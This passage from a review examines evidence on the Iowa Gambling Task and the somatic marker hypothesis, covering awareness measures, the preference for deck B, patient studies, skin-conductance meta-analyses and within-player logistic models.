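The Iowa group relied instead on the patients who could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The group saw a milder form of this gap between knowledge and action in Maia and McClelland's data, where healthy students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

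Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation for the healthy players' choices. A player who knows which deck is ahead but is unsure what each one pays still has a good reason to try the others, because a deck that looks worse may turn out to be better. This doesn't explain the choices of the patients, who kept losing money on decks they had already identified as bad. In 2004, Maia and McClelland had suggested that the patients' brain damage might cut the connections from conscious knowledge to behaviour and bodily responses. That would explain both their choices and their missing sweat responses without somatic markers, but Maia and McClelland had no direct evidence for it.

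The two sides also disagreed about timing. The Iowa group argued that healthy players began to sweat before choosing from bad decks when they had, at most, a hunch. Maia and McClelland replied with a new analysis of their own data, using the Iowa definition of the good decks. By card 50, on every measure, at least 80% of the students knew that decks C and D were the good ones. If each student had picked a deck at random, a result this high would have occurred less than once in a hundred experiments. The 1997 hunch period began at about card 50, and the difference in sweating was not significant before then, so players could have been sweating because of what they knew.

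### Betting on one's own choices

Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tried to measure awareness without asking people questions. In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007), they had people make a decision and then bet on it. In the gambling task, as Scientific American describes it, each player took a card and bet either $20 or $40. Players who know they have chosen well should make the larger bet, so those who often choose well but bet low seem not to know it. Players did not consistently bet high after good choices, and the researchers concluded that the players were not aware of choosing well.

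According to Zapata and colleagues, players who answered the open 1997 questions made good choices before they showed awareness, while for players who answered the detailed 2004 questionnaire, good choices and awareness appeared at the same time. Persaud concludes that detailed questions create the awareness they are supposed to measure. But the same pattern would appear if the players were aware all along and the open questions failed to detect it. The bets were supposed to decide between these explanations, though how well they do so depends on whether people bet high whenever they know they are right.

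Players who dislike losses may bet low even when they have a correct hunch, so their bets may understate what they know. Suppose a player is 60% sure of a choice and bets pay even money. A $40 bet gains $8 on average and a $20 bet gains $4, so the larger bet adds only $4 but doubles the possible loss. Zapata and colleagues cite Konstantinidis and Shanks's *Don't bet on it!* (2014) among the works that criticise wagering because of loss aversion and because the best betting strategy is hard to define.

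Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth tested this in a different task, where people learn the hidden rules behind strings of letters. Persaud reports that people who were more averse to risk bet less but did not report less confidence. Dienes and Seth then let people bet either on their own answer or on a random process, so risk aversion gave them no reason to avoid betting on their own answers. Even when people chose the random process, their answers were better than chance. People may therefore have unconscious knowledge in that task, but its rules are much harder to put into words than the payoffs of the Iowa task's four decks.

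Zapata and colleagues replaced bets with confidence ratings. They had 44 people play online and 47 in a laboratory, and after each choice the players rated from 1 to 4 how sure they were that it was good. The researchers measured awareness as the probability that a random good choice had a higher rating than a random bad one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that a player's confidence does not distinguish good choices from bad. In both experiments, players with higher values also chose significantly better in four of the five blocks of 20 cards. Few people played well without showing awareness, fewer than the number who showed it but did not play well.

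Zapata and colleagues conclude that awareness is necessary for good play but does not guarantee it. Their evidence is limited, because average play was never better than chance in either experiment, and the disputed claim concerns people who have started to choose well. They also used the Iowa definition of a good choice. In the first block of the laboratory experiment, confidence was significantly higher for bad choices than for good ones. Decks A and B are usually ahead at that stage, so many of these players may have been judging their own results correctly, even though the result looks like a failure of awareness.

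### Deck B and the meaning of choosing well

In their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks concluded that healthy players learn to tell the good decks from the bad ones and know consciously how each deck pays. Other researchers objected that this conclusion was premature, partly because of new findings that many healthy players keep choosing deck B, which loses money overall even though only one card in ten carries a loss.

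The usual score hides this because it adds decks A and B together. Chiu and colleagues obtained Maia and McClelland's original data and counted the cards from each deck separately:

| Average number of cards taken | Group with the 1997 questions | Group with the 2004 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Deck A | 14.40 | 14.50 |
| Deck B | 27.00 | 21.95 |
| Deck C | 30.65 | 30.95 |
| Deck D | 27.95 | 32.60 |

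Both groups took significantly fewer cards from deck A than from any other deck. Half the cards in deck A carry a penalty, and every penalty is larger than the $100 win. Deck C has just as many penalties, but they usually only cancel the $50 win. Chiu and colleagues infer that players choose mainly by how often they lose, and call this short-sighted. They also cite a review by some of the same researchers, which found a preference for deck B in 58 of 86 studies.

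In the 2004 data, healthy students avoided deck A much more than deck B, the other bad deck. "Preference" is too strong a word for their choices from deck B, because a player with no preference would take 25 cards from each deck, and the questionnaire group took fewer than that from B. Chiu and colleagues also count player 41 as favouring rare losses, because he took 61 of his 100 cards from decks B and D. But 24 of these were among his first 30 cards, and after that he showed almost no preference.

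Choosing deck B isn't always a sign of ignorance either. Maia and McClelland noticed that players often needed two losses of $1,250 before leaving it, and that some went back later because they had worked out that a run of safe wins usually follows a large loss.

Chiu and colleagues think their reanalysis makes the 2005 debate unwarranted, since both sides assumed that healthy players learn to pursue long-term gains. But the two sets of findings can be reconciled, because a player only had to rank one of the best decks first to pass Maia and McClelland's tests, and could still think well of deck B. Player 36 did this after card 40, when she rated deck C highest but thought the winnings from deck B were "still pretty high". She went back to deck B and lost another $1,250.

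The reanalysis is a bigger problem for the usual measure of good play. Someone who never touched deck A and divided 100 cards equally among the other three would take about 67 good cards, more than either group averaged, without knowing that deck B loses money. The score can still be useful for comparing groups. It differed significantly between patients and controls in 28 of 41 clinical studies that Chiu and colleagues surveyed. But a positive score may mean only that a player dislikes frequent losses, so researchers who want to know when people start to choose well need to count each deck separately.

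## Whether bodily signals guide the choices: tests from 2001 to 2026

In its 1996 recordings, the Iowa group found that people sweated more before choosing bad cards, and took this as a trace of the signal that steers people towards the good decks. But the sweating could also result from what players know, or reflect how much money is at stake on the next card, and the recordings alone don't show which explanation is right.

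### What a response before a card could mean

Dunn and colleagues add that the sweating may be left over from the previous card, or may begin once the player has settled on a deck and is waiting for the result. In 2003 Amiez and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a simplified version of the game, and the monkeys' skin conductance rose in anticipation of a reward only after they had decided. Skin conductance changes slowly, so a response in the five seconds before a person takes a card may have been triggered before or after the decision.

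Another problem is that researchers assign each response to the deck the player finally chooses, although the player may have considered several. Someone who considers the bad deck B, sweats, and then takes a card from the good deck C has been warned successfully, but the sweating is recorded as coming before a good choice. The sweating recorded before bad choices comes from occasions when the player chose the bad deck anyway. Dunn and colleagues point out that one could even conclude from this order that sweating makes choices worse. The Iowa group's interpretation requires the warning to build up over several bad choices before it changes a later one.

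Timing could also produce the difference. Players draw from the bad decks mostly early on. If they sweat less as they get used to the game, the bad decks would look more arousing than the good ones.

Sweating and good play don't always go together either. In 2004 Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into thirds by how well they played a modified version of the game. Only the best third sweated more before bad choices than before good ones, although the middle third also learned to play well. Conversely, Bechara and Hanna Damasio reported in 2002 that about 20% of healthy adults play badly, and that some of them show normal anticipatory sweating. They described such players as risk-takers who override their markers. They may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and it makes markers compatible with both good and bad play.

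### Players who receive less feedback from the body

If signals from the body guide the choices, people who receive fewer of these signals should play worse. North and O'Carroll tested this in 2001 with patients whose spinal cords had been severed at the sixth vertebra of the neck, an injury that blocks much of the feedback from the body below. Dunn and colleagues report that these patients played as well as healthy people.

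In 2004 Heims and colleagues tested six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that produce responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate. These patients took significantly more good cards than the comparison group. A deficit could easily go undetected in a sample of six, but the small sample does not explain why the patients did significantly better.

The evidence on the other side is thin. The Iowa group found mildly impaired play in 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a nerve disease that reduces signals from the body to the brain, but had published this only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review. In 2004 the group also studied people with epilepsy who had implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a major route from the internal organs to the brain. The patients improved during the game when the stimulation was secretly switched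 on, but started well and got worse when it was off. Their overall scores did not differ between the two conditions.

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer the negative results in two ways. First, some bodily signals still reach the brain in each condition. Hormones and the nerves of the face still carry information after a spinal injury, and people with autonomic failure still receive signals from their muscles. Second, the brain can simulate a bodily state through the as-if body loop, and people who have lived with an injury for years may have come to rely on this more.

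Both answers are reasonable, but together they let patients' poor play count as evidence for somatic markers without letting good play count against them, since good play can be attributed to the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues doubt that any experiment could block both the as-if loop and every route from the body. They suggest testing patients soon after an injury, before they can adapt, and scanning their brains for signs of the loop.

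There are two reasons to doubt that the as-if loop can fully rescue the hypothesis here. First, brain scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that represent the state of the body and that the simulation would need. These patients should have had trouble with both loops, although a smaller region may still work well enough. Second, Bechara proposed in 2004 that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when outcomes are predictable. If so, the as-if loop should help little in the gambling task, which the Iowa group designed to be uncertain. However, Bechara did not explain why predictability should determine which loop people use, and Damasio had earlier suggested that adults may use the as-if loop more often in general.

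The patient studies therefore count against the claim that people need sweating, or feedback through the spinal cord, to play well. They provide little evidence about a marker that stays inside the brain. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, note that defenders of the hypothesis, including Bechara, acknowledge that its most vulnerable part is the evidence for the body loop.

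### Knowledge and sweating in the same players

Maia and McClelland used a questionnaire to show that players know a good deal by card 20, but they did not measure the players' sweating, so somatic markers might still have appeared before that knowledge.

Guillaume and colleagues measured both sweating and knowledge of the decks in 30 healthy people in 2009. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, summarise the results. Players sweated more before bad choices, and those with a larger difference in sweating between bad and good decks played better. So did those who knew more about the decks. If sweating were simply a by-product of knowledge, the difference in sweating should correlate with knowledge, but it did not. This is weak support for two separate influences on play, because in a group of 30 a correlation below about .36 would not have been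 significant. Guillaume's group asked about the decks only after the game, so the study could not show whether knowledge or sweating came first.

Fernie and Tunney questioned their 32 participants, mostly postgraduate students, while they played for real money. Half answered the open questions from 1997, and the other half filled in Maia and McClelland's questionnaire. Before each card, players had to wait five seconds and consider their choice, which gave the researchers a fixed period in which to record anticipatory sweating.

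On average, players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. For the questionnaire group, this estimate counts only players who kept naming one of the best decks in every later round of questions. By a looser standard, this group knew enough at about card 22. Both groups began to favour the good decks between cards 31 and 40, about when their knowledge became stable.

Anticipatory sweating did not differ between the decks either before or after players had this knowledge. If sweating had followed knowledge, a difference should have appeared later in the game. The result is evidence that people can learn the game without a measurable difference in anticipatory sweating, but it doesn't establish whether knowledge or the sweating difference comes first when both occur. Fernie and Tunney acknowledge that a null result cannot prove their case and that other measures, such as heart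 rate, might have detected a bodily signal.

Fernie and Tunney did find that, among players who acquired knowledge, penalties from the bad decks caused more sweating before the knowledge appeared than after it. They suggest that such reactions might be the first stage in forming a marker. In 2003, Suzuki and colleagues had also linked reactions to learning in a study of 40 Japanese students. Those who reacted more strongly to results learned faster, while anticipatory sweating was unrelated to their choices. But a large early loss is also surprising and informative, so a strong reaction to it may only show that the player noticed it.

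A 2006 study by Gutbrod and colleagues provides better evidence about the order of events. Healthy players chose well long before their anticipatory sweating began to differ between the decks, so in those players, at least, this difference appeared too late to explain how they had learned.

### How strong the link is across studies

In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy participants and combined the results of 17 in two meta-analyses. They used one to test whether anticipatory sweating goes with better play, and the other to test whether people sweat more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones.

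| Question | Studies | People | Combined correlation (r) | 95% interval | Weight of the largest study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sweating go with better play? | 15 | 1,147 | .22 | .17 to .27 | 40% |
| Is sweating greater before bad decks? | 8 | 678 | .10 | .04 to .16 | 68% |

A correlation of .22 means differences in sweating account for about 5% of the variation in how well people play (.22 squared is .048). If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average sweating score has about a 57% chance of playing better than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The second correlation, .10, is even smaller. It corresponds to a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between responses before bad and good cards, so the response before a bad card would be larger only about 56% of the time.

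The second result is also less secure. If journals publish small studies mainly when they find an effect, the small studies in a meta-analysis tend to report larger effects than the big ones. Simonovic and colleagues found this pattern for the difference between decks, but not for the link with performance. Two experiments with 12 students each had correlations of .73 and .77, while the study of 445 people that dominates the analysis had .09. The other five studies, with 206 people in total, average about .06 when weighted by size, too close to zero to count as an effect.

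The link with performance is more consistent, but it may not mean that sweating guides play. In 14 of the 15 studies, the sweating score was the average response before bad cards minus the average response before good ones. Good players take most of their bad cards early. If sweating declines during the game, their average for the bad decks will come mostly from the early period, when sweating is high, and their average for the good decks mostly from later. They would then have a higher sweating score than poor players even if no response had influenced a choice. Understanding the decks might also both raise players' sweating scores and improve their results.

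Later studies of this kind have the same limitation. Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, let 29 students play without a time limit. Those who sweated more before bad cards than before good ones made less risky choices than those with the opposite pattern. Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025), in *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, measured how strongly 42 students blinked after a sudden loud noise. This startle reflex is stronger when people are in a negative emotional state. Better players blinked less strongly, but the researchers tested the reflex after the game, when poor players had just lost money and may have been in a worse mood.

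### Making a deck unpleasant

An experiment can test causation more directly by giving players an emotional reaction to a deck and observing their choices. Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2021), in *Normatively Irrelevant Affective Cues Affect Risk-Taking under Uncertainty*, assigned 147 students to three groups. One group heard an unpleasant sound, which had nothing to do with winning or losing, whenever they took a card from a bad deck. Another heard it with the good decks, and the third played the usual game.

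Players took fewer cards from the good decks when those decks came with the sound. An emotional reaction to an option can therefore change how often people choose it, in line with the somatic marker hypothesis. When the sound came with the bad decks instead, players sweated more before choosing from them than from the good decks. But they played no better than the group that heard nothing, so if the extra sweating reflected a warning, it did not affect their choices.

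In 2024, Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues replaced the sound with a disgusting picture and tested 134 adults (*Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*). The picture again reduced choices from the good decks, though only in the first 20 cards, and again did not help players avoid the bad ones. The researchers had usable sweating data from 94 people and heart data from 115. Neither measure differed between good and bad decks or changed over the game in any group. Pupils shrank during the game in two of the groups, but their size did not differ between the decks either.

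Priolo and colleagues had predicted that the picture would confuse the somatic markers of people who saw it on the good decks, and they took the lack of a difference in sweating as confirmation. But people who saw no picture showed no difference either, so the picture cannot be the reason. With only about 30 people per group, the study could have missed an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis.

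### Averages and single choices

Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues argue that most of this research has tested the wrong thing. The somatic marker hypothesis is that, within a person, a bodily signal before a choice influences that choice. Researchers have usually reduced each player's 100 choices to a total and the 100 bodily responses to an average, then compared players.

The two comparisons can give different answers. Players who concentrate hard may sweat more throughout the game and also play better, so that across players, more sweating goes with better choices. Yet each of those players might sweat most just before taking a risky card. Inferring the pattern within each player from the pattern across players is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between averages. Totals also hide learning, since a player who moves from bad decks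 to good ones can get the same score as one who does the reverse.

Their solution is to split each response into two parts. Suppose a player's average response is 0.2 units and the response before card 12 is 0.5. The player's average, 0.2, says how much this person sweats in general, and the remaining +0.3 says how unusual this moment is for them. A player who averages 0.6 and has the same response of 0.5 gets −0.1 for that moment. The model then predicts every card separately:

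log odds of a bad card = starting level + a × time + b × (player's average response) + c × (response before this card − player's average response)

The odds are the chance of taking a bad card divided by the chance of taking a good one. The coefficient b compares players with each other, and c compares each player's calmer and more aroused moments. The starting level and the learning rate, a, can vary from player to player, and another term lets c change during the game.

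The criticism applies less well to the 2019 meta-analysis than Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper. They describe its first result as a link between performance and average sweating over the whole game. But most of the studies behind that result had subtracted responses before good cards from responses before bad ones, which largely removes a person's general level of sweating. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues are right, though, that one score per player cannot show whether a response influenced the next choice.

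They applied the model to the 49 players in Priolo and colleagues' 2021 experiment who had played the usual game. Priolo and colleagues had found no significant link between sweating and deck type in this group. In the new analysis, the odds of taking a bad card were 14% higher when a player's sweat response was one standard deviation above their own average (odds ratio 1.14, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.28). Players' average sweating made no significant difference.

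The effect is small, and the 14% estimate applies only to the first card, where the model's time scale starts. At that point a typical player has about a 55% chance of taking a bad card, and the stronger response is associated with a rise to about 58%. The estimates imply a 4% increase in the odds by the middle of the game and a 5% decrease by the end. However, this change over time was not significant (p = .070), and the effect was significant only for about the first 30 cards.

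Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues consider the result consistent with the somatic marker hypothesis. They suggest that markers develop early in the game as preconscious signs of risk that appear before risky choices, and that the same signals may push players towards the safe decks later, once they understand the decks better. Only the later effect would amount to guidance towards good decisions, and the data do not establish it. Early in the game, players were more likely to take a bad card when they sweated more.

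An early marker could be positive, as Damasio's theory allows, since the bad decks are usually ahead at that stage and may attract the player. But arousal before a large stake would produce the same result without any marker, since a player who has already decided to take a card from deck B has reason to be excited or nervous.

In the original game, the bad decks always have the larger stakes, so even a better statistical model cannot separate these explanations. The altered decks of 2002 did separate them, and sweating increased with the size of the stakes. Applying the 2025 model to a game of that kind would be a stronger test. If sweating still predicted the choice of a high-stakes card when that card was the better choice, arousal would be enough to explain it. Evidence that sweating guides choices would require more, such as a strong response while a player considers a losing deck, followed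 by a move to another deck.
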